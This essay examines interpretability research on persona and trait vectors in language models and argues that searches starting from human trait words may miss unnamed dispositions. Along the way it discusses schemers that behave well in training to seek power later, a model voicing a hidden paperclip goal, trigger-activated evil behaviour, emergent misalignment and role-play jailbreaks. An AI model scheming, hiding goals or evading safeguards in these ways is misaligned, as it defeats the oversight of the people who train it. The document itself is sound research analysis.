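# What searches for personality traits in language models miss when they start from human trait words

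## Trait directions, and why it matters how many there are

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. People often describe these models as they would a colleague, calling them patient, flattering or evasive. Over the past few years, researchers have looked inside the networks for whatever corresponds to such descriptions. For many trait words, they have found a pattern in the network's internal numbers that grows stronger when the model behaves that way, and that changes the behaviour when they alter it directly. Researchers usually start with a trait word such as "sycophantic", prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and compare the internal numbers in the two cases.

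When researchers collect many trait directions, most of the variation among them tends to lie along a few dimensions. Some writers on AI safety hope this means that training can give a model only a limited range of characters. But a search that starts from trait words cannot find a tendency that nobody has a word for, so the small number of dimensions may reflect the word lists as much as the models.

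A *disposition* is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, whether or not a word for it exists. A *trait* is a disposition that has a human name. A *persona* is a character that a model can enact, made up of many dispositions. A persona can behave differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends, but is still one persona because character and situation together predict the writing.

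### Activations, directions and steering

A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the *activations*, and revises the list at every layer of the network. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry holds. A *direction* is a vector in that space. Much of the research here rests on the "linear representation hypothesis", which *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) summarises as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as a mind, explains how to measure how strongly a concept is present: one drops a perpendicular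 from the point onto a line running in the concept's direction and notes where it lands.

A common way to find the direction for a trait is to subtract two averages. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out the recipe. Take N prompts, and for each one write a response that shows the behaviour and a response that does not. Run both through the model and record the activations at one layer, a⁺ for the response with the behaviour and a⁻ for the response without it. Then average the differences:

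v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Suppose a model had only two activations, and a researcher had three prompts. The flattering responses are at (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), so their average is (5, 6). The candid responses are at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), so their average is (2, 2). Subtracting the candid average from the flattering one gives v = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Along this direction, the flattering average is at 7.8 and the candid average is at 2.8.

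The direction at right angles to it is (4, −3). The six responses differ along this direction too, from −0.4 to 1.2, but both averages are exactly 0.4. If some other disposition varied along (4, −3), the subtraction would remove it completely. The subtraction is meant to do this, so that a researcher looking for flattery doesn't get other dispositions mixed in. But it also means that the method can find only the direction for the contrast somebody chose to set up.

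*Steering* means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is writing, so that h becomes h + αv. With α = 0.5, the point (2, 2) moves to (3.5, 4), halfway from candid to flattering. If the text then becomes more flattering, the direction plays some part in causing the behaviour. Steering works unevenly, though. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* cites earlier results in which success was hard to predict because it depended mostly on the dataset and the target. The layer also matters, and Beckmann and Butlin note that the effect peaks in a narrow band of middle layers. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona it is enacting. One trait word may therefore stand for several directions, which makes them harder to count.

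Principal component analysis summarises a cloud of points by the directions in which it spreads out. The first component is the direction with the most spread, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large component, while a round cloud has components of equal size. When a few components account for most of the spread, or variance, the cloud has a low *effective dimension*, however many numbers it takes to write down each point. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applied the method to 385 trait directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The first component accounted for 37 percent of the variance, the second for 22 percent, and the third for less than 10. The result depends on which points are included. Directions for near-synonyms of "kind" and "cruel" alone would probably form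 a cigar in any model.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require a list of traits. It is a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. After training, researchers work out what each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, stands for, for instance by reading the texts on which it is active or by steering with it. They have found latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that injecting these into a model's activations produced the corresponding behaviour.

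### From few directions to few dispositions

Developers build a chatbot in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text of every kind, so it must predict how many different sorts of people write, argue and behave. In *post-training*, developers train it further on dialogues and reward good answers, so that it acts as a helpful assistant. The case for few dispositions starts with an unexpected result of further training. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes expressed anti-human views and recommended violence when answering questions unrelated to insecure code. A control model trained on secure code gave no such answers.

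Beckmann and Butlin, who recount the experiment, argue that examples of bad code cannot plausibly have taught the model what a malicious character would say about politics or dinner guests. They conclude that the model must already have contained that character, and that the training shifted it along an existing "evil" direction. They say this could happen because a common lightweight form of fine-tuning can learn to add one fixed vector to the activations on every pass through the network. If that vector lies along a persona direction, the fine-tuning is a form of steering.

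So post-training seems to move models along a few persona directions. The argument also requires those directions to exist before post-training begins, and there is evidence that they do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from copies of a model saved during pretraining and found that even early ones still steered the post-trained model. It concludes that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them, which seems right for the traits it tested. The result is weaker evidence that post-training adds nothing new, because the method only tests directions that already exist in an early copy and would miss a disposition that arose only in post-training.

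Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic propose that pretraining gives a network a large repertoire of characters, and that post-training mostly elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model and credit the general idea to earlier writers. One reason they give is that post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new. The other is that nearly all post-training data consists of dialogues that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written, so reusing the machinery for simulating people is an easy way to fit it. They compare this reuse with evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes instead of growing new ones. They acknowledge that some internal features are specific to post-trained models, though in one study these made up less than 1 percent of features.

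If post-training selects from a repertoire that varies along only a few directions, it may be able to produce only a few dispositions. Marks and colleagues write that their model "constrains the hypothesis space", meaning that dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than unpredictable alien drives, but they do not express this as a count of dispositions. Africa and Irving (2026) make the argument in terms of dimensions in *Thousand-dimensional structure*. They hope that models vary along something like a thousand dimensions, which would be far easier to study than a trillion parameters. They do not believe that models vary only between good and evil, which would leave developers a single number to get right. Even a few dimensions could hold many distinct goals, since ten directions with ten distinguishable positions on each allow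 ten billion combinations.

The argument bears on how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later for its own goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, traces much of the case for expecting schemers to a counting argument. Many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, so there are in some sense more schemers than non-schemers that training could produce. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this kind of counting as evidence, because the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that neural networks always memorise their training data and never generalise.

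A different reply is based on persona selection, the idea that post-training draws on characters learned from human text. If it does, the number of conceivable goals matters less than the share of schemers among the characters that post-training can select. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the idea in roughly this way to dispute the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. He writes that post-training is believed to select personas more than it focuses a model on a wholly new goal.

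The reply makes scheming less likely only to the extent that the repertoire contains few schemers, and it does contain some. Amodei himself adds that a model could pick up a power-seeking persona from fiction. Marks and colleagues report that when researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. The repertoire may also matter less over time. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists imitation of human text as one of several influences on a model's motivations, and predicts that it will weaken as developers apply more reinforcement learning (training by reward). *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona selection roughly describes current models, but argues that pretraining text contains no superintelligent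 character to select, so heavy training would have to extrapolate beyond anything in that text.

### What a list of names can miss

A simpler objection to the evidence is that researchers found the directions by looking for named traits. Persona vectors, the best-known of these methods, require only a description of the trait in ordinary language, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as a convenience. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) surveys the common methods and finds that they differ mainly in how many contrasting examples they use and where in the network they read the activations. Somebody still has to choose the contrast. The counts of dimensions also depend on what researchers chose to look for. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) needed only 4 to 19 components to cover 70 percent of the variation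 among their persona directions, but they first drew up a seed list of roles to extract directions for.

A low count from a seed list could mean that models vary along few dimensions, or that they vary along many and the list samples only the part that people talk about. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, for example, the two main components closely match a two-dimensional structure that earlier research found in how people judge personality. The model may have learned the human structure and little else, but the directions came from texts describing human behaviour, so the search had little chance of finding a different structure even if one existed.

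Marks and colleagues, who are proponents of persona selection, warn of a "streetlight effect": representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that arise in post-training, in which case researchers would mostly find the kind that supports the theory. *Persona Cartography*, which trained models to show more or less of the standard human personality traits, says that models may have "weird personas" that human psychometrics cannot predict. Its first search for them used no list of traits. The researchers collected 2,500 conversations, gave the model a 72-item questionnaire at the end of each, and recovered four factors, which they named Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution. This search was less constrained, but a questionnaire can only pick up differences that its items ask about.

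The definition of a persona can also leave things out. Beckmann and Butlin count something as a persona only if one can interpret it as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They allow that a model might have a stable profile that makes no psychological sense, which this definition would exclude. Even a true finding that personas are low-dimensional would not apply to such a profile.

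How serious a gap is depends on what kind of disposition the search missed. An **unlisted disposition** has an ordinary name that the researchers left off the seed list. Chen and colleagues, who developed persona vectors, extracted vectors for seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. A stable tendency to be stubborn would be unlisted in their study. This kind of gap is easy to fix, since anyone can add the word and run the search again.

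A **describable disposition** has no ordinary name, but a sentence or two can describe it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. English has no word for a tendency to switch to a less informed character when asked about a forbidden subject. A search for "dishonest" might well miss it, because Bob really does not know and Alice is not the one answering. Researchers can write contrasting examples for such a disposition as they would for any trait, but first someone has to think of the description, which is the hard part.

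An **undescribed disposition** is one for which nobody has found an accurate short description. Nobody can give an example in words, because an accurate description would make it a described disposition. People can still identify it by its effects, using a vector, samples of what the model writes with the vector added and with it removed, and a record of which test scores change and by how much. Someone with that material could detect the disposition in another conversation, or suppress it, without being able to say what it makes the model tend to do.

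## Persona vectors: a search that begins with a trait name

Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their main advance was to automate the search for a trait direction. A researcher enters a trait's name and a short description, and language models write the prompts, produce the examples and grade them. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Persona vectors* (2025), the pipeline can in principle extract a vector for any trait, "given only a definition".

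### How the word "evil" becomes a vector

The researchers used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and ran some experiments on the other four traits. The education company DeepLearning.AI describes the steps in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which reused the method, gives further details. For evil, the steps are roughly these:

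1. A researcher supplies the name and a description, which for evil refers to clear, harmful intent toward others. Both are in ordinary human words.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation). One might tell the model that it is an evil AI, and the other that it is a helpful AI. The trait word therefore also determines what counts as the opposite. Contrasting evil with "indifferent" instead would probably give a somewhat different vector.
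3. Claude also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how people should treat animals. The pretraining study used 20 questions to extract each vector and 20 others to test it. A tendency that appears only in, say, long programming tasks has little chance of showing up in the answers.
4. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they are. The pretraining study also had it score coherence, and discarded answers that failed either test. An answer can be strange in some other way without affecting its evil score.
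5. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer, average those over all the answers on each side, and subtract.
6. They choose a layer and test the vector by steering. Steering with the evil vector makes the model talk about unethical acts. The usual measure of success is the score for the named trait, so the word influences the choice of layer too.

Only the averaging and subtraction in step 5 involve no words. The formula is almost the same as the one in the previous section, except that discarding answers can leave different numbers on the two sides:

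v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum is over D⁺, the set of answers that show the trait, and the second is over D⁻, the set of answers that do not. The sets contain |D⁺| and |D⁻| answers, and h(x) is the average activation over answer x at the chosen layer.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, so the vector leaves out any disposition that appears equally in both. For example, if a model always steered users away from one particular subject, whether it was playing an evil AI or a helpful one, the vector would not capture that tendency.

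The choice of word can even stop the search from working. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried 53 traits on two open models. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there was nothing to average. The researchers then extracted a vector from a fine-tuned variant that did comply. This vector steered the original model toward evil, so the standard search had missed a direction that the model could respond to.

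Zeng and colleagues also found that steering did little for traits the models already showed. In both models, all nine traits connected with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since a score of 90 has little room to rise. Still, the method seems better at finding departures from a model's normal behaviour than at describing that behaviour.

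A judge that scores text for a named trait may also give the model a high score for sounding as if it has the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a similar pipeline to extract an altruism vector from a Qwen model, and tested it in economic games where the model had to divide money. In a game where one player decides how much of $100 to give away, steering with the vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. But in another game, where the model owed someone compensation, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the amount offered by only half.

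The gap was larger for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang tested this with a game about trusting a player who had betrayed the model. As they steered the model toward forgiveness, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less so. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only around $30, as a cautious first step. The vector seems to have captured how people talk about forgiveness better than it captured forgiving behaviour.

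Sun and Zhang also found that strong steering away from altruism sometimes made the model more generous. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may not lie at opposite ends of one direction, even though English treats them as opposites. However, *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors for opposing traits pointed in strongly opposed directions. The method might partly explain this result, if the prompts that suppress one trait describe its opposite.

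In the pretraining study, different ways of eliciting the same trait all produced vectors that worked for steering, but each brought out different aspects of the trait. The study defines a persona in practice as a description together with a rubric for scoring it, so a disposition that nobody has described can't count as one.

### Movement during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the vectors could track how training changes a model. They built some datasets to induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and others that only contained mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems. The experiment on predicting trait changes used eight fine-tuning datasets, according to DeepLearning.AI. After fine-tuning, the researchers compared how far the model's activations had moved along each vector with how strongly its answers showed the trait. In their summary of the paper, also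 titled *Persona vectors*, they report that the two were "strongly correlated" for both intended and unintended personality changes.

Training on one set of flawed maths answers made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. This shows that the method can detect unintended changes. But the researchers were already looking for these three traits, and had a vector and a scoring rubric ready for each. If the flawed maths had also made the model stubborn, or given it a tendency without a name, this comparison would not have revealed it.

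Other evidence suggests that the vectors affect the behaviour rather than just correlate with it. Subtracting a vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Adding the vector *during* fine-tuning worked better. The models learned less of the trait and lost little or no general ability. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine because, when the researchers supply the evil direction themselves, the model doesn't need to change its own weights in that direction to fit the bad examples.

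The researchers could also use the vectors to predict, before fine-tuning, which datasets would produce stronger traits. For each dataset, they compared the answers in the training data with the answers the original model would have given, and measured the difference along the vector. Datasets with larger differences produced stronger traits after fine-tuning. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, the same measure picked out some harmful examples that neither people nor a model judge had found obviously suspicious. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector.

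That last result counts somewhat in favour of starting from names. Few people would define sycophancy to include romantic role-play, so the vector apparently picked up something broader than the dictionary meaning. A trait word that roughly matches a disposition may be enough for the search to capture parts of it that the word leaves out, though this doesn't help when no word is close.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar relationship in models trained to act evil only after a trigger phrase. Without the trigger, both the evil score and the movement along the evil vector stayed near normal. With it, the answers that moved furthest along the vector also had the highest evil scores.

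A model can acquire even a named trait without moving along that trait's vector. Chen and colleagues tried penalising movement along a trait's vector during training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this failed because the model learned to represent the same trait along other directions.

In their summary, Chen and colleagues leave open how many dimensions persona space has, whether it has a natural "persona basis" (a set of directions that could be combined to produce any persona), and whether some traits are harder to reach with linear methods. Their experiments were not designed to find such a basis, since the researchers chose the seven traits themselves.

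### Why a strong correlation is not enough

The correlation in the fine-tuning results leaves out all movement at right angles to the vector, so it doesn't show that training mostly moves models along named trait directions.

Suppose three fine-tuned models move 1, 2 and 3 units along the evil vector, and their evil scores rise by 20, 40 and 60 points. The correlation between movement and score is exactly 1. It stays at 1 if each model also moves 10 units in some direction perpendicular to the vector, but the evil vector then accounts for only about 1, 4 and 8 percent of the squared lengths of their shifts. (Squared lengths are convenient because the squares of perpendicular lengths add up to the square of the total length.) The correlation would be the same whether the perpendicular movement was a new disposition, a change of subject matter or nothing of interest.

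In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and computed a "misalignment" direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Some of their models used LoRA, which trains small additions to the network's weights, whereas full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A higher LoRA *rank* lets these additions change the weights in more ways.

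| Fine-tuning method | Cosine between shift and misalignment direction | Share of squared length along it | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The *cosine* measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for the opposite direction. Squaring it gives the share in the third column. The models with higher cosines gave more misaligned answers, as we would expect if the direction matters. But at least 97 percent of the squared length of every shift was in other directions.

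### The residual test

A more direct approach is to ask how much of a fine-tuning shift the named vectors leave unexplained. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, average the activations of each, and subtract to get the shift Δ. Then find the *span* of the named vectors, which is everything one can reach by adding together multiples of them. The projection PΔ is the point in the span closest to Δ, and the share left over is

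r = ‖Δ − PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The previous section used a model with two activations and a flattery vector of (3, 4). Suppose fine-tuning shifts this model's activations by (5, 0). The shift covers 3 units along the flattery vector and 4 units at right angles to it, so its cosine with the vector is 3/5, or 0.6. The vector accounts for 9/25, or 36 percent, of the shift's squared length. Most people who work with these vectors would consider a cosine of 0.6 high, but it leaves 64 percent of the squared length unexplained.

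To find how much of a shift several trait vectors explain together, one projects the shift onto their span. Adding up the squared cosines can give the wrong total because trait vectors overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found clear correlations among the vectors for the Big Five personality traits, such as between agreeableness and openness, and forcing the vectors to be completely independent made them worse at steering. If a shift has a cosine of 0.5 with each of two vectors at right angles, together they explain 50 percent of it. If the two vectors instead have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, they explain only 28 percent, since most of what the second captures is already in the first.

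The result should also be compared with chance. In a space of d dimensions, the span of k independent vectors will contain on average k/d of a random shift's squared length. For ten vectors in 3,584 dimensions, that is about 0.3 percent, so 36 percent would be far above chance. Longer lists capture more by chance, and the span of 385 trait vectors, the number used by one study in the previous section, would contain about 11 percent.

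But random directions are probably too easy a comparison. A model's activations spread out much more in some directions than in others, and two unrelated vectors may look similar because both lean toward the directions with the most spread. Researchers can correct for this by *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the activations spread equally in every direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions of two models, one trained on risky financial advice and the other on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their cosine was 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it, so most of the apparent similarity came from the uneven spread of the activations. A good residual test should therefore report results with and without whitening, and should also include a comparison with vectors for things unrelated to character, such as formal and informal writing.

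### How much is left over

Drake and Eberstadt come closest to running this test, although they used two directions and no list of named traits. They measured movement along the misalignment direction and along the difference between the post-trained model and its base model. Every fine-tuned version of the post-trained model moved back toward the base model. The cosines between these shifts and the difference direction were between −0.75 and −0.80, so that direction accounts for 56 to 64 percent of each shift's squared length. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so their shares can be roughly added. For the rank-32 model, this leaves about 35 to 43 percent of the squared length outside both.

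The large movement toward the base model was about the same whether the training data contained insecure or secure code, so it can't explain why only some of the models became misaligned. The much smaller movement along the misalignment direction seems to matter more. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22 percent. The share of squared length is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction affects behaviour, and a remainder of only 2 or 3 percent could still contain an important disposition.

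Nadaf tested how persona directions affect behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. He extracted a small set of persona directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions from a fine-tuned model as it wrote reduced misaligned answers by 36 percent (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 52 percent), while removing random directions had almost no effect. About two thirds of the misaligned behaviour therefore remained after he removed the directions that a human description had identified. Nadaf notes that the rest might arise through other mechanisms, or that removing directions during generation might just be a weak intervention.

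*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found a comparable gap without starting from a list of traits, using a dictionary method that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the latent with the most influence on misaligned behaviour had cosines of only 0.171 and 0.175 with two persona directions. Each direction therefore accounts for about 3 percent of the latent's squared length, even though no other latent was more similar to them. Steering with the latent affected several kinds of misaligned behaviour, so a direction can control behaviour that people have words for while overlapping little with the vectors those words produce.

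Fine-tuning shifts could still have few dimensions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models on seven named traits and examined how the activations moved before projecting them onto any trait. Five components covered 97 to 99.5 percent of the variation in these unprojected movements, well above the share in matched random data. But the main analysis used only four datasets, and repeated measurements of four training runs will tend to fall along a few directions in any model. Even if the shifts do vary along five directions, all five could lie outside the span of the seven traits. Lu and colleagues found that their persona components covered only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations from ordinary chat responses, and they think the rest is probably content and syntax.

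### What might be in the remainder

Even a large remainder could come mostly from the subject of the training data, rather than from dispositions that have no name. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, and found that the differences in their activations contained information about that subject even when both models were given unrelated text. A model trained on bad medical advice might represent medicine more strongly in all contexts, which would add to the remainder but would not be a change in character.

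Style is harder to separate out. Nadaf also extracted directions for differences in style and topic, and found that his persona directions shared about 18 percent with the style directions and 10 percent with the topic directions. The span of the named vectors therefore probably includes some style too. There may be no sharp boundary between style and disposition, since people would call a constant tendency to give short answers a style if it seemed harmless and a disposition if it meant leaving out warnings.

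Some of the remainder will be noise. Researchers can estimate the shift twice, using different texts, and keep only what appears both times. They can also repeat the training with different random seeds, since a list of trait names should not be expected to explain differences that come from the seed. When Drake and Eberstadt trained several models on the same insecure code, with the same method but different seeds, the cosines between the models' misalignment directions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. So 29 to 44 percent of the squared length of one direction fell outside another.

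Researchers have to steer with the remainder to find out whether it affects behaviour. They could add Δ − PΔ to the original model's activations during tasks unrelated to the training data, then compare the results with steering along random directions of the same length. The people comparing the outputs should not see the original list of traits, or they may notice only the differences that are on it. If the model keeps bringing up medicine, the remainder probably represents a topic. If the model makes different choices across many subjects, and does so again with the remainder from another training run, a disposition is probably missing from the list.

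A negative result would be harder to interpret. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a base model along the misalignment direction mostly made its text incoherent. But when they moved a direction from one model to another model that shared only its pretraining, it produced misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. So a direction may carry a disposition that only some related models can express coherently.

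If steering reveals a disposition, researchers can try to name it. If the steered model seems stubborn, for example, they can extract a vector for stubbornness, add it to the list and project the shift again. If the remainder shrinks much more than it would with an extra random vector, and steering with the new remainder no longer makes the model stubborn, then the list was only missing the name of the trait. If the effect persists after every word they try, they can try longer descriptions.

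## The Assistant Axis: counting dimensions from a list of roles and traits

Seven trait vectors are too few to show how many dimensions personas vary along, because they can span at most seven dimensions. Lu and colleagues extracted hundreds of vectors from each of three models, for whole characters as well as single traits, and looked for the main directions along which the vectors differ. Beckmann and Butlin describe the resulting persona space as "remarkably low-dimensional". Lu and colleagues' result is probably the most direct evidence that models' characters vary along only a few dimensions, but every vector came from an entry on a list of roles or traits.

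### From a list of roles to a cloud of vectors

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles by iterating with Claude Sonnet 4. The roles include jobs, such as editor and consultant; human types, such as gamer and procrastinator; and nonhuman entities, such as ghost, leviathan, hive, and egregore (an occult term for a group mind). Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role.

Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, using five prompts per role, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The researchers wanted questions that different characters would answer differently. For example, an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should disagree about people who take credit for others' work. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the model had fully played the role, had shown some of its attributes while still calling itself an AI, or had not played it. The researchers discarded responses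 that didn't play the role and averaged the activations for full and partial performances separately, so one role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis.

"The Assistant Axis" repeated the process with 240 traits, also listed with Claude's help, and used the persona-vector method for these. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

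| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variance | Trait vectors | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 239 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 240 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 240 | 7 |

If Gemma's 448 role vectors had pointed in random directions, explaining 70 percent of the variance would have taken well over 200 components, so 4 is strikingly few. But reaching 70 percent took almost five times as many components for Llama, with the same roles and questions, so it is hard to give persona space a single number of dimensions. The 70 percent threshold is also arbitrary, and the other 30 percent could be spread over hundreds of components.

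In every model, the roles needed at least as many components as the traits. One possible reason is that a role brings many dispositions with it. A prompt to act as a pirate needn't mention any trait, so the vector can include any tendency the model shows when it plays a pirate, even ones nobody thought to list. A trait vector comes from a contrast that the prompts state explicitly. If this is right, a list of roles restricts the search less than a list of traits does.

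### What the leading components seem to mean

Principal component analysis produces directions without labels, so Lu and colleagues interpreted each component by looking at which vectors aligned most closely with it. The first role component has characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. They interpreted it as a measure of how close a character is to the Assistant. The model's ordinary responses fell very near one end of the range on this component, and somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

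The second component is harder to interpret. In Qwen and Llama it seems to run from collective characters, such as swarm and hive, to individual ones, such as teenager and procrastinator. In Gemma it looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic roles. The researchers put question marks after their labels for the third component.

Different models have different activation spaces, so the researchers couldn't compare their components directly. They measured the cosine between each component and every role vector, then correlated the resulting lists between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, while Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs. The trait components were more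 consistent, with no correlation below 0.70 among the first three.

Anthropic's summary of the study takes the shared first component as a sign of something general about how language models organise characters. That seems fair for the characters on the list. But the shared component doesn't show that the list is complete, because all three models received the same roles and questions, so any kind of character missing for one model was missing for all of them.

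The researchers also defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, by subtracting the average of the full role-playing vectors from the average activation of the default Assistant. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. Steering along the axis changed how the models behaved. For example, when Qwen was steered away from the Assistant and asked, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The researchers also kept activations from falling below a set value along the axis. This cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that use a character to get around a model's safeguards) by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

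These experiments are good evidence that the Assistant Axis affects behaviour, whatever else the list left out. But the claim that it is the *main* way personas differ does depend on the list. Lu and colleagues call the axis the leading component of persona space in their original abstract, but in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version they say only that the models have such an axis.

The way the responses were sorted may have enlarged the first component. The two vectors for a role differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI, so including both probably adds variance along an Assistant-like direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait analysis had no such split and its first component was similar, with traits such as calm and conscientious at one end and flippant and impulsive at the other.

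The researchers also tested Gemma's base model, the version before post-training. They ran the post-trained model's role-play responses through it and extracted the vectors again. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, so the researchers suggest that the components come from pretraining. But the base model was reading another model's responses rather than playing the roles itself, so the result shows that the two models represent the same text in similar ways. Subtracting the mean before the comparison would also have removed any disposition that post-training added equally to every role.

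### A different list, a different main axis

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same 240 questions with a different list of roles. Their 75 roles represent interests on five scales, from individuals to nations and global bodies. A worried parent is at the bottom, a hospital administrator is in the middle, and the president of the World Bank is at the top. They subtracted the average vector for the two smallest scales from the average for the two largest. In all four models, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the first principal component, which accounted for 31 to 53 percent of the variance.

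One of the four models was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that Lu and colleagues had used. In their analysis, the default Assistant was near one end of the first component, but on Qin and colleagues' axis it was at the 44th percentile of the roles. In the two smaller models, the new axis had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis, giving squared overlaps of 5 and 12 percent.

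The studies differ in other details, such as prompt wording, but the list is the obvious explanation. Qin and colleagues chose roles that varied in social scale, and social scale became the main axis. The models may well represent both scale and closeness to the Assistant, but which component has the most variance depends on the differences the researchers put into the list.

### How a list changes the count

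Suppose a list produces n vectors v₁, …, vₙ with mean m. The variance along a direction u of length 1 is

variance along u = (1/n) Σ ((vᵢ − m) · u)²

If u is at right angles to every vector on the list, each term is zero, and so is the variance. Every component with non-zero variance lies in the span of the vectors analysed. A model's behaviour could therefore differ greatly along u, and principal component analysis would give those differences no weight. Real vectors contain some noise, so the variance along u would be small rather than exactly zero, but the analysis would not identify u as a missing disposition.

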